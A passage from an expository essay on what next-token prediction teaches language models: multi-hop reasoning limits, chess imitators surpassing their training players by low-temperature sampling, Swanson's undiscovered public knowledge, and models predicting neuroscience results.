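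Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed a model of training in 2023 that makes this more precise. In their quantization model, what a network learns comes in separate pieces, which may be facts or skills, and the network learns them in order of how often they help. Suppose the $k$-th most useful piece matters for a share of tokens proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, where $\alpha$ is a small positive number, and that each piece saves the same number of bits wherever it matters. After the network has learned the first $n$ pieces, the loss still to be removed is proportional to

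$$\sum_{k>n} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \;\approx\; \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

Researchers find that loss falls roughly this way as models grow. Under the quantization model, this smooth curve could come from many small, sudden improvements. The curve flattens quickly. If α were 0.1, the network would have to learn roughly a thousand times as many pieces to halve the remaining loss.

If this is right, models learn common reasoning procedures early because those procedures help on so many pages. If letting a model think then gains little, that would be partly because it already does the common kinds of reasoning without writing anything down. Rarer and harder inferences would come later, as would an enormous number of rare facts, so the next thing a model learns could easily be a fact.

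There are good objections to this picture. It gets its curve by assuming that the usefulness of the pieces follows a power law, so the curve is weak evidence for that assumption. Learning is also often gradual. And as Michaud and colleagues acknowledge, many tokens depend on several skills at once, like the 4.28 in the acetic acid example. Arora and Goyal's theory allows for such combinations. In it, a model's ability to combine skills improves at about the same rate as the skills themselves, so a model could become good at combinations it has rarely met in training.

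A further objection is that the order of learning can't depend only on how often a piece helps and how much it lowers the loss each time. Some pieces would be useful but are too hard for the network to learn, because it can do only a limited amount of reasoning in one pass through its layers.

### How much reasoning fits in one pass

A model that must immediately answer "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" has to find Nikola Tesla's age at death, 86, in its earlier layers and use it to look up the element, radon, in later ones. Researchers call this two-hop reasoning. *Opening the Black Box*, a 2026 survey of how language models reason in several steps, names the number of layers as the main bottleneck. A model with too few runs out of layers before it reaches the answer. In one set of experiments the survey describes, Meta's LLaMA-2 models reliably found the intermediate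 fact but often failed to use it for the second step.

It is hard to test fairly whether a model can combine two facts in one pass, because it may have seen the complete answer in training. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) avoids this problem by training models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. Without a chain of thought, the models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one. So they could do two steps in one pass, depending on how they had learned the facts.

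The question about Tesla comes from Redwood Research's *recent llms can do 2 hop and 3 hop*, for which Ryan Greenblatt built a new set of such questions from real facts. With no chain of thought, Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from late 2025, correctly answered 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop ones. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released earlier that year, got 31% and 7%, better than its successor, Opus 4.5. Adding a hop cut Gemini's success rate by a little under half and Opus 4's by more than three quarters. If each further hop had the same effect, Gemini would answer about 19% of four-hop questions and Opus 4 about 2%, but an extrapolation from two points is not very reliable.

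Xu (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured how many steps models can plan within one pass when nobody shows them the steps. The models had to find a path through a network of points, which Xu varied to control how many steps ahead they had to plan. Small models trained from scratch discovered strategies for planning up to three steps ahead. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five after further training on the task, and GPT-5.4 reached seven after seeing a few examples. Going from tiny models to some of the largest in the world therefore added only about four steps. Models that had discovered a strategy for up to five steps could apply it to problems that needed as many as eight, so discovering a strategy seems to be harder than carrying it out.

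Pretraining puts a model in a similar position whenever an author omits the working, as the mathematician did with the integral. If models can't discover strategies of more than a few steps from final answers, the loss on such lines will remain however often they occur. Xu's task was artificial, and a model that has read many worked integrals may recognise the right substitution without any search. For long calculations that no one has written out, though, ordinary pretraining may not be able to teach the reasoning that would lower the loss.

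A theoretical result suggests the same. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) distinguishes parallel tasks, which a model can split into parts and work on at the same time, from serial tasks, in which each step needs the result of the one before. Adding sixteen numbers is parallel, because a model can add them in pairs, then add the resulting sums in pairs, and finish in four rounds. Following a chain of references from page to page is serial, because each page must be read to find the next. The paper concludes that no training method can compress the reasoning for a serial task into a few tokens. Meaningless filler tokens give a model more computation before it answers, but they make that computation wider, not deeper, so they help only with parallel tasks.

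Zelikman and colleagues compare Quiet-STaR with an earlier experiment in which researchers trained a model with an extra "pause" token that contains no text. With the token, accuracy rose from 26.9% to 28.8% on CommonsenseQA but fell on GSM8K. Written thoughts helped much more in Quiet-STaR, as one would expect if part of the benefit comes from having intermediate results to read back, although the two experiments used different models and training.

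Developers are also trying to make models reason more deeply without writing out the steps. A looped language model runs its internal state through the same layers several times before it predicts, and *LoopRPT* (2026) trains such a model with rewards for next-token reasoning. *Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) has a model feed its internal states back into itself at selected places, and trains the results to match the tokens that come next. This method did substantially better than ordinary models on mazes, Sudoku and a test of logical reasoning. Those tasks are designed to require planning, so the gains don't show how often predicting ordinary text requires it.

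When authors write out their reasoning steps, a model can learn to predict each one and later combine them in its own chain of thought. Loss on ordinary text therefore mainly measures how well the model predicts individual steps, and doesn't show how long a chain it can build from them.

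## Testing whether a model can outplay everyone it learned from

Most writing has no score, so it is hard to tell whether a model has become better than the writers it learned to predict. This is easier to test in chess because players have ratings. On Lichess, a free website where people have played more than a billion games, a player's rating goes up with wins and down with losses. According to *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024), a player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about 75% of the time. Researchers can therefore train a model only on the games of players below a certain rating and see whether it plays above that rating.

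Zhang and colleagues, who proved the limit on equally weighted experts mentioned earlier, ran this experiment. They started from about a billion Lichess games played between January and October 2023 and trained 50-million-parameter models on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. Each model learned to predict the next character in a string giving a game's moves and then its result. It was never given a board, the players' ratings or the rules. Because the result came last, nobody could use the method one commenter in the 2023 debate had suggested for getting stronger play, which was to write "White wins" above an empty game.

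Each trained model then played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, which at full strength is far better than any person. Zhang and colleagues had rated these levels at about 1550, 1840 and 2140, based on several hundred games on Lichess. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

### Copying the players or counting their votes

A model that predicts moves perfectly will not play better than its best source if it simply draws its moves from its own predictions. Suppose *k* players each contribute equally to the data in every position. The perfect predictor's probability for a move is then the average of the players' probabilities. Let $R(f)$ be the average reward that a way of playing $f$ earns, such as the chance of winning after each move. For the players $f_1,\ldots,f_k$,

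$$R(\text{model}) \;=\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \;\le\; \max_i R(f_i)$$

The copy therefore plays like a typical contributor.

The model can escape this limit by using its predictions differently. Temperature is a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most probable outputs. If $p(m)$ is the model's probability for move $m$, then at temperature $\tau$ it plays $m$ with probability

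$$p_\tau(m) \;=\; \frac{p(m)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{m'} p(m')^{1/\tau}}$$

At a temperature of 1, this is the model's own prediction. Near zero, the model always plays the move it considers most probable.

Suppose that in every position each player finds the best move 40% of the time and plays each of three weaker moves 20% of the time. A model that copies them exactly also finds the best move 40% of the time. Lowering its sampling temperature raises that to 57% at 0.5, 84% at 0.25, and nearly 100% close to zero. The model now plays better than every player it learned from, although it has learned only how often they choose each move. Lowering the temperature has the effect of a plurality vote, in which the most common move wins even without a majority.

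The voters don't have to be good players. Zhang and colleagues also consider players who are each expert in one kind of position and guess in all the others. With ten such players and 20 legal moves, the best move gets 10% from the one expert and 4.5% from the nine who are guessing, or 14.5% in total. Every other move gets 4.5%, so the most popular move is always right.

A vote can also make play worse. Suppose 60% of players make the same mistake and the other 40% find the best move. A model that copies them faithfully is right 40% of the time, but the same model near zero temperature is always wrong. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model can beat its best source at low temperatures if and only if it would also do so by always choosing its most probable move. Whether a vote helps therefore depends on whether people make different mistakes or the same ones.

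Training doesn't reward the vote. In the first example, the faithful copy has a log loss of 1.9 bits per move, all of it entropy. A predictor that put 97% on the best move and 1% on each of the others would play far better but lose 4.0 bits, because people play one of the other moves more than half the time. So the same network predicts people best at a temperature of 1 and plays best near zero. Committee betting and the mixture of authors improved prediction by combining what different people knew, but here the gain in play comes entirely from how someone uses the predictions afterwards.

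### What the chess models achieved

At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, though the paper elsewhere gives about 1450 for the first model. The gain from 1000 to 1500 is large, since the usual rating formula predicts that a 1500 player scores about 95% of the points against a 1000 player. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

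To find out where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues took 100 games that the weakest model had played near zero temperature against the lowest level of Stockfish. For each move, they sampled 100 alternatives from the same model at temperature 1 and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each. The low temperature raised the average chance from 37.8% to about 40%. In most positions it made little difference, but in a few it added more than 5 percentage points. Someone rated 1000 may play sensibly for thirty moves and then give away the queen, but if different players make different blunders, the most popular move will usually not be a blunder.

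The researchers think the third model failed because the stronger players were less varied. In their view, a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random errors. As evidence, they found that in positions that came up more than 100 times in a sample of a million games, players' choices varied most in games capped at 1000, less in those capped at 1300 and least in those capped at 1500.

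This fits the explanation but only weakly supports it. Most middlegame positions occur only once, so the measurement mainly covers openings and endgames. Variety also isn't the same as scattered error. Players who choose among five good openings add a lot of variety without making any mistakes, while a trap that nearly everyone falls into causes many mistakes but adds little variety.

The two successful models also ended up at much the same strength despite learning from different players, so about 1500 may have been the limit for a model of this kind. The models' size is unlikely to be the reason. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report in *Chessformer* that a network with only 9 million parameters, trained to reproduce a strong engine's evaluations, played at about 2040 by scoring the position after each legal move. That rating is on a different scale, though, and the network was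 given the board position directly. Having to reconstruct the board from a list of moves may have held Zhang and colleagues' models back.

Evidence from other imitators suggests that voting does not recover everything that makes play strong. Maia is a set of networks that each learned to predict the moves of Lichess players in a 100-point band of ratings, such as 1100 to 1199. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports that the weakest Maias, at low temperature, seem to beat the players they imitate. From one band to the next, the networks improve much less than the players do. The network trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 is clearly weaker than they are, except in games so fast that players have almost no time to plan. Similarly, in Go, networks that learned purely by imitating top-level games have not got past the middle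 of the expert range on online servers.

Strong players calculate several moves ahead, but an imitator has to match the result in one pass through its layers. An imitator of weak players gains more by dropping their scattered mistakes than it loses by not calculating, while the reverse is true for an imitator of strong players. The exception for very fast games supports this explanation, because people can't calculate much in those games either.

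Zhang and colleagues write that their result gives no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't. They say they have shown only the removal of errors and no new abstract reasoning. In their setting, the best move must already be the most popular one, so somebody must have been playing it.

### Does playing better help in predicting people?

If prediction rewarded reasoning deeper than the author's, we might expect the strongest chess programs to predict human moves well. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) tested this in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, the paper that introduced Maia, using about 500,000 positions from each of nine rating bands. They left out the first ten moves of each game (five by each side), which players often memorize, and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock.

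Stockfish chose the same move as the human player 33% to 41% of the time, depending on how deeply it searched. For Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself, the rate rose from about 26% for an early, weak version to 46% for the strongest. Both are far above the 5% expected from picking at random among 20 legal moves. People often play good moves, so knowing which moves are good helps in predicting them. But every Maia network predicted the moves of players rated 1100 to 1900 more accurately than any version of either engine, and the best reached 52.9%. The Maias also predicted serious mistakes better than the engines did.

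Most Maia networks were best at predicting the moves of players rated slightly above those they had trained on. The network trained on 1100-rated players did best on 1200s, and the one trained on 1500s did best on 1700s. This makes sense if the most popular move among 1100-rated players is one that slightly better players make more reliably.

Later models improved on these rates mainly by representing people and positions better. The table gives the percentage of human moves that each model matched on two test sets. The first set has games with 8 to 15 minutes per player, and its figures are averages over three skill groups. The second has faster games from 2022.

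| Predictor | Built to | Slower games | Faster games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, best of three depths | win | 40.4 | – |
| Leela, best of three versions | win | 44.5 | – |
| Maia | predict people | 51.4 | 51.6 |
| Maia-2 | predict people | 53.3 | 52.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | continue text | – | 53.7 |
| Allie, without search | predict people | – | 55.7 |
| Allie, with search | predict people | – | 55.9 |
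| Maia-3 | predict people | – | 57.1 |

Maia-2, a single network for all skill levels, lowered perplexity from 4.67 to 4.07, or about 0.2 bits per move. Monroe and colleagues' largest network for predicting people's moves, Maia-3, has 79 million parameters. They found that showing a network the last seven positions as well as the current one considerably improves its predictions, although the extra positions have almost no bearing on which move is best. The earlier positions help because people follow plans, which their recent moves reveal.

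The engines ignore what people are like, so their results don't settle whether calculation helps predict human moves. A fairer test adds some calculation to a model of people. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tried this by letting Maia look ahead with a small search, and its accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. Jacob and colleagues later got a different result with the same networks by tuning how closely the search stuck to the moves the network predicted people would play. With a good setting, accuracy rose from 51.1% to 51.3% on players rated 1100 and from 53.2% to 54.3% on players rated 1900. When the search strayed too far from the network's predictions, accuracy fell. So calculation helps predict people, and it helps more when they are better at calculating.

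Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, extended this to the strongest players on Lichess. Stockfish evaluates the 16 moves that a smaller Maia-3 considers most likely, and a small added network uses the evaluations to adjust Maia-3's probabilities. In fast games by players rated above 3000, this lowered the log loss by 18.5% and raised accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1%. The additional training could account for some of the improvement, so Carlson trained two smaller-scale versions on identical data, one with Stockfish's evaluations and one without. The version without them improved on Maia-3 by only about 0.5%. The evaluations lowered the loss by a further 2.3% for players rated 2800 to 2900 and by 9.6% for those above 3000. Between 2500 and 2800 the full system gained only about half a percent, but Carlson had supplied few engine evaluations for that range, so this is weak evidence about whether calculation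 would help there.

Cheating may explain some or all of this result, because players who used an engine without getting caught would be easier to predict with one. Before Carlson removed them, known computer accounts and accounts flagged for breaking Lichess's rules made up at least three quarters of the data above 3000. Applying the same method to Go makes cheating less likely to be the full explanation. In Go, search lowered the log loss by 1.8% on professional games from 2014 and 2015, before players could study with superhuman programs, and by 2.2% on games from 2025. It made almost no difference on amateur games.

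These experiments show that prediction rewards reasoning up to the author's own depth. Stockfish calculates much further ahead than any person, but its evaluations help predict moves because the strongest players often see the same refutation and avoid the losing move. If an engine found a winning sacrifice that no person would consider, a predictor that moved probability onto it would lose more bits. Chess is a hard case for the claim that prediction rewards reasoning beyond the author's, because everything the players know about the position is on the board. Other text may report a thermometer reading or trial result that a deeper thinker could anticipate, but in chess the only such outcome is who eventually wins.

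### Votes among the authors of text

Zhang and colleagues looked for the same effect outside chess. They tested several language models, with 163 million to 7 billion parameters, on questions about Wikipedia passages and found that lower temperatures gave better answers. This shows that voting helps with text too, but the test did not compare the models with the people who wrote their training data, so it can't show that any model surpassed its sources.

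*A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, a 2025 follow-up, uses a controlled setting to separate three ways an imitator can outperform everyone it learned from. The first is denoising, in which sampling at low temperature removes scattered errors, provided the errors are uncorrelated. The second is skill selection, in which the model gathers knowledge from specialists, provided they mostly produce data within their own speciality. The third is skill generalization, in which the model learns to combine what different experts know. This requires training data with enough varied phrasing and examples of such combinations.

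Skill selection should work better in text than in chess. Chess players must move even in positions they don't understand, but people who know nothing about acids seldom explain how to calculate a pH. So written answers to technical questions come disproportionately from people who know something about them. This is much less true of subjects everyone has an opinion on, such as diet or the causes of crime.

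Shared errors are a bigger problem in text than the chess results might suggest, because people learn from the same textbooks and copy one another. In the acetic acid example, a student who turns the ratio upside down gets a pH of 5.24 instead of 4.28. If this is the most common mistake, a model at low temperature may give 5.24 every time when it predicts answers on a forum where most of them come from confused students. The model also gives more weight to the kinds of people most likely to have written the text so far, so a badly phrased question can change whose answers influence its prediction.

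*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) compared scattered and shared errors. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions in English. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the data, the errors were random. In the other, the wrong solutions to each type of problem all used the same false rule. A model that only matched the frequencies in its data would give half the probability to the correct solution and half to the wrong ones combined.

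When the wrong solutions in its training data had random errors, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59% of the probability, somewhat more than its share of the data. When the wrong solutions followed a false rule, the correct one got 49%. When the model always chose its most probable next character, it solved 53% of a set of test problems after training on random errors and 36% after training on false rules. When only 20% of the training solutions were correct and the rest had random errors, the correct solution still got 36% of the probability. But when a false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, the models preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons.

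This resembles the two voting examples, with solutions in place of moves. The models are tiny by current standards, and the same measure showed no preference for correct solutions in the three smaller models trained on this data. Krestnikov also withdrew several claims from an earlier version, including the claim that models favour the truth because true rules take less space to store. As evidence on larger models and real errors, Krestnikov cites TruthfulQA, a test on which language models repeat falsehoods common among people.

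Unlike a chess move, an answer in text can be worded in many ways, which divides its probability among the wordings. Suppose 45% of writers give the right answer, in three equally common wordings that begin with different words, 25% give a wrong answer that is always worded the same way, and the other 30% give various other answers. The right answer is the most common, but a model at low temperature will produce the wrong one, because its single wording has a probability of 25% and each wording of the right answer has only 15%. One remedy is to generate several answers at a higher temperature and count how often each conclusion appears, as Zelikman and colleagues did with the eight attempts at each arithmetic problem. This works well for numbers, which are easy to compare, but it is much harder to tell whether two essays on the causes of the First World War agree, or which deserves the higher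 rating.

Where answers can be checked and people's mistakes are scattered, a model trained only to predict text can probably answer more reliably than any of the people who wrote that text, by doing consistently what some of them already do. Skill selection and skill generalization go further, because the model may know or combine things that no single writer does. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* leaves out what it calls skill discovery, in which a model acquires an ability that none of its sources had.

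## Testing whether a model draws conclusions no author wrote down

By the mid-1980s, some medical researchers had reported that dietary fish oil makes blood less viscous. Others had reported that people with Raynaud's disease, whose fingers and toes turn white and numb in the cold, can have unusually viscous blood. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, was the first to publish the conclusion that fish oil might therefore help these patients. He called conclusions of this kind undiscovered public knowledge. A language model should be well placed to find them, as in the invented example of the food and the joint condition.

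*Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected* (Swanson, 1987) compared 25 articles on what fish oil does to the blood with 34 on how similar changes might relieve Raynaud's disease. The citations did not show that the two groups were related. In a later letter, Swanson reported that researchers at Albany Medical College had run a controlled trial of fish oil in 32 patients and concluded that it may improve tolerance of cold.

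Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, describe a general pattern in which one literature shows that A affects B, another shows that B affects C, and neither refers to the other. They worked out seven examples in ten years. One example connected magnesium deficiency to migraine through eleven indirect links. More than twelve research groups later reported either a deficiency in migraine patients or an improvement when patients took magnesium. In another example, researchers already suspected that the drug indomethacin protects against Alzheimer's disease, but the new link suggested that it might also make patients' mental difficulties worse.

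The inference is usually easy, but finding the right pair is hard because the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the literature. Swanson and Smalheiser wrote a program that took two sets of article titles from MEDLINE, a medical database with 8 million records at the time, and listed the words common to both sets, leaving out about 5,000 uninformative ones. An expert still had to judge which of the shared words meant anything. Swanson and Smalheiser could check that a connection was not in print, but they could not tell whether somebody had already thought of it without publishing it. The same limit applies to any claim that a model has found something new.

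### Patel's question

Dwarkesh Patel has asked on his podcast why language models have made so few discoveries when they know far more than any person. Gwern calls this a genuine puzzle in the 2025 essay *LLM Daydreaming*, because tens of millions of people had seriously used chatbots by then.

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, suggests two explanations. The first is that a model's parameters stay fixed while people use it, so it cannot build on what it works out. Gwern compares this to severe amnesia, and knows of no one with that condition who made a major discovery. The second is that a model computes only when someone gives it a task, while people keep thinking in the background and sometimes notice an unexpected connection while doing something else. Gwern proposes a "daydreaming" loop that would give models something similar. A program picks two stored ideas at random, one prompt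 has the model look for a connection between them, and a second has it judge the result. Good results are added to the store, where they can be paired with other ideas.

The loop would be expensive. Gwern's rough upper limit, based on the human brain, is 20 times as much background thinking as ordinary work, which few customers would pay for. Judging the ideas would probably be an even bigger problem than the cost, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. A million findings make about 500 billion pairs. At 1,000 tokens per pair, a model would have to generate 500 trillion tokens, some 350 times as many as the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model was trained on. Suppose 500 of the pairs were valuable and the judging step wrongly approved one worthless pair in a thousand. The 500 real discoveries would then be mixed with about 500 million false ones. Gwern's proposal relies on good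 ideas being easier to recognise than to have, which is true of puns, but recognising a good idea in medicine can take a clinical trial.

Other replies explain the difficulty differently. Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, considers whether models need to do physical experiments, but notes that this would not explain the lack of mathematical progress. He also wonders whether somebody simply has to build the right software around the models, as others have done for programming. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has since found in *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) that mathematical discovery has sped up somewhat, though it warns that this is hard to measure objectively.

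In the comments on Gwern's essay on the forum LessWrong, one reader disputed that models had produced no insights at all. The examples included an anecdote about a model that solved a step in making a chemical and plausibly explained why its solution worked. A web search and some asking around had turned up no earlier discussion of it, but nobody seems to have checked the story independently. Another comment proposed that it would be more useful to ask whether any method gets a model to produce and recognise scientific insights on its own as often as human scientists do. The commenter agreed that models had not managed this so far.

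### Why the loss may not reward a connection

Part of the answer may be that pretraining rewards a model for making a connection only when the connection helps it predict some text. For fish oil and Raynaud's disease, such text would include a report of the Albany trial.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that fish oil thins the blood of 80% of patients, that 60% of patients with thinner blood improve while 20% of the others do, and that the oil has no other effect on the disease. The chance that a patient on fish oil improves is then

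$$P(C\mid A)\;=\;\sum_B P(C\mid B)\,P(B\mid A)\;=\;0.6\times 0.8+0.2\times 0.2\;=\;0.52$$

A model that never combined the findings might predict the rate among all patients, say 25%. If a report listed each patient's outcome, a model that had combined the findings would need about 0.24 fewer bits per patient on average to encode the outcomes. This advantage lasts only until the report enters the training text, after which a model can memorize the result. A general ability to combine findings would help more, because it would apply to every first report of this kind, but first reports make up a very small part of all text.

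In *Why think step by step?*, Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) study a chain of variables in which each influences the next and the training data only shows neighbours together. A predictor learns roughly the right probabilities for neighbours. For variables further apart, no training example penalises a wrong answer, and under the paper's assumptions the best predictor spreads its probability evenly over all possible values. The paper proves that the same predictor's estimate is closer to the truth if it fills in the intermediate variables one at a time, because every step uses a relationship it has seen.

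To test this on language models, Prystawski and colleagues invented ten networks of 100 yes-or-no variables and trained a small model from scratch on a million samples from each. In the main version, each sample showed only a cluster of closely linked variables, and 25 strongly related pairs never appeared together. When asked to predict one variable in such a pair directly from the other, the models tended to answer with how common each value was overall. When the models first generated values for other variables of their own choosing, they came very close to the true probabilities after about 120 million tokens of training. A model that saw nearly all the variables in every sample, including these pairs, needed more than three times as much training to do as well by direct prediction. When the clusters consisted of variables that had little to do with one another, the intermediate steps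 did not lead to accurate answers, because the models had learned no reliable links between them.

These models were trained only on prediction, so prediction can teach both the separate links and how to combine them. But the experimenters chose strongly related variables, and real findings often have weak or uncertain effects. They also named the variable they wanted in every prompt. In Swanson's example, that would be like asking the model whether fish oil helps with Raynaud's disease. A model that can answer correctly when asked may still never raise the question itself, so a good score on such a test is compatible with Patel's puzzle.

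### Two facts without a chain of thought

Prystawski's result predicts that a model asked to join two separately learned facts will do badly if it has to answer immediately. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* tested this with invented people. For example, a model learned from one set of sentences that Russ is married to Hay, and from another that Hay was born in a town called Showing. The researchers then asked it where Russ's spouse was born. They used 693 such trios of names. The training data also included the answer to the two-step question for 450 of them, to show the model the task, and the other 243 served as the test.

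All four models, including GPT-4o, learned the individual facts and could mostly combine them when they wrote out the steps. Without the steps, they scored no better than chance. To check whether the models failed because they had stored the facts in the wrong order, the researchers forced one model to learn the first facts in its lower layers and the second facts in higher ones, but it still failed.

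Two changes did help. When the two facts appeared in the same training document, the model could answer some of the two-step questions immediately. The paper suggests that Russ then directly predicts Showing, because one follows the other on the page. A human writer has then already done part of the joining. The other change was to use a real fact for the second step. For example, a model learned which programming language an invented person liked best, and had to name the language's creator. It got about 20% of such questions right. Since it knew more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, it succeeded in roughly a third of the cases in which it presumably knew both facts.

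In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) controlled all of the text their models were trained on. They invented 100,000 people, gave each one a birthday, a university, a friend, an enemy and a few other attributes, and trained small models on their biographies. After further training on questions, the models correctly answered 97% of single-fact questions about people they had not been asked about before, but only about 1% of questions that combined facts, such as when someone's friend was born. Increasing the size of the model from 124 million to 774 million parameters made no difference.

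Karmim and colleagues then expanded the pretraining text with sentences that joined two facts about only some of the people. For these people, accuracy on two-step questions rose to as much as 76%. For everyone else, it stayed between 1% and 2% in all nine formats of the added text. The models may have reached 76% more by remembering than by joining facts, because the added text had already made joined statements about those people. The researchers conclude that the models learned associations for particular people rather than a general method.

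If large models worked the same way, they would have little chance of noticing Swanson's connection in a single pass, since no text mentioned fish oil and Raynaud's disease together. But there is good evidence that large models do better with real facts. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt tested models on questions like the one about Tesla's age, designed so that guessing the most common answer would score below 5%. GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-step questions right, and Gemini 3 Pro, released more than two years later, got 60%. Gemini reached that score when it was given meaningless extra tokens, the numbers from 1 to 300, before it answered, and got 46% without them. Gemini's reasoning cannot be switched off, so Greenblatt used a workaround, and he allows a small chance that the model sometimes did hidden reasoning. On four-step questions all the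 models scored at or near chance, well below the 19% that Gemini's scores on shorter questions would suggest.

Accuracy also depends on how familiar the facts are. Claude Opus 4's score on two-step questions rose from 31% to 52% when Greenblatt used only facts he thought were better known. When he put tables of all the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 answered every two-step and three-step question correctly. So retrieving facts from memory seems to be harder for these models than combining them.

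A test that uses real facts may measure recall, because some web page may already have joined those facts. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model that had often seen her name near "United States" could answer correctly without knowing the year. The researchers therefore removed questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in training. The best models still joined the facts about 80% of the time when the missing middle item was a country, but only about 5% of the time when it was a year.

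Fish oil and Raynaud's disease are linked through blood viscosity, and the evidence was scattered across a few dozen specialist articles. This link is more like the obscure cases, where models do poorly in a single pass, than the famous ones. The inference would be easy for a model using a chain of thought, but only if someone asked it about the connection.

### When many documents depend on the same hidden fact

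The loss can reward a conclusion that no document states if enough documents depend on it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 further on sentences giving the distance or direction between a known city and "City 50337". The hidden city was Paris, but none of the sentences said so. All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, and the researchers added random error to the distances so that the model could not match them with memorised figures. They trained it on about 5,000 of these sentences for each of five hidden cities.

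After training on statements of distances from hidden cities, GPT-3.5 could predict their distances to faraway cities with an average error of 283 kilometres. More importantly, it could say which country a hidden city such as City 50337 was in and what people ate there, although it had never trained on such questions. It answered without a chain of thought or any of the distances in its prompt, and its answers beat a baseline that used the same questions about the wrong hidden cities. GPT-3.5 did much worse when the researchers instead put up to 200 of the distance statements in its prompt and had it answer immediately, so it probably worked out the cities' identities during training.

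Other tasks in the same paper had models infer the bias of a coin from individual flips, or a function from individual input-output pairs. One function divided a number by three and rounded down, and a model that had only seen pairs such as input 19 and output 6 could write out the rule. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on each of the four tasks the researchers gave to both. Results varied a lot, and the models failed to learn some of the functions at all.

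In all these tasks, the hidden fact saves bits on many predictions. Knowing that City 50337 is Paris helps with each of the 5,000 statements about it, and storing "Paris" takes far less room than storing 5,000 distances. Swanson's connection would have saved no bits in 1986, because no text depended on it. Treutlein and colleagues also started with chatbots that had already been trained on more than prediction, although the new training consisted of predicting the answers in the added documents.

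The hidden facts in these experiments were simple. A person with a map and a ruler could have found Paris from three of the distances. Treutlein and colleagues leave open how far the ability extends to more complicated facts. Such an extension would matter for science if, for example, thousands of routine case reports reflected a cause that none of their authors suspected. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes related findings, including that models absorb more from sources that have proved reliable elsewhere in the training text than from unreliable ones. A model that gathers evidence from thousands of papers would need to favor reliable sources, since many of the papers will be wrong.

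### Predicting the results of experiments

Swanson's examples can't test current models, which were probably trained on his papers. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) used newer findings. Experts rewrote summaries of studies published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023, changing the outcome but keeping the background and methods the same. For example, a rewritten summary might say that a brain region's activity decreased when it had increased. The version to which a model gave the lower perplexity counted as its choice. The test, called BrainBench, therefore directly measures whether log loss is lower for the real outcome.

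On 200 pairs of summaries, where guessing would have scored 50%, the models averaged 81.4% and 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%. If everyone either knew the answer or guessed, the models knew about 63% of the answers and the scientists about 27%. Counting only people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on each item raised the human score to 66.2%.

Base models did better than versions of the same models with further training for conversation. This is one of the few results on the question that are clearly due to training on prediction, since the best performers had no other training.

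To look for signs that the models had memorised the summaries, Luo and colleagues compared how well an ordinary file-compression program could shrink each text with how well the models predicted it. A text that is hard to compress but easy for a model to predict has probably appeared often in its training data. Lincoln's Gettysburg Address showed this sign and the BrainBench items did not. However, the check can't detect a text that a model has read only once. For some models with public training data, scientific articles known to be in that data looked much the same on this check as articles known to be absent.

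Two other checks are more persuasive. If drafts of the older studies had leaked into the models' training text, the models would have done better on studies from early 2023 than on later ones, but they did not. Luo and colleagues also trained a fairly small model from scratch on published neuroscience, leaving out the test items and all preprints (papers posted online before a journal has reviewed them). That model outscored the experts too.

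So the models were probably predicting results they had not read. Luo and colleagues suspect that the models did not reason their way to these predictions, and that a good guess about an experiment draws on "many noisy intertwined signals" from across the field. They proposed testing whether a chain of thought would improve the scores, but did not run the test.

Several of their findings support this suspicion. Models with 7 billion parameters did about as well as much larger ones, which would be surprising if the task required difficult inference. Items that were hard for one model were usually hard for the others, with an average correlation of 0.75, but the correlation between models and experts was only 0.15. The experts and the models evidently used different information. The models may have learned many weak regularities, such as how often a certain kind of lesion impairs a certain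 kind of memory, that no individual could have collected.

*Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on scientific text written backwards also excelled on BrainBench. These models process a study's conclusions before its methods, so they can't be reasoning from the methods to the result as a scientist would. They can still judge how well the parts of a summary fit together.

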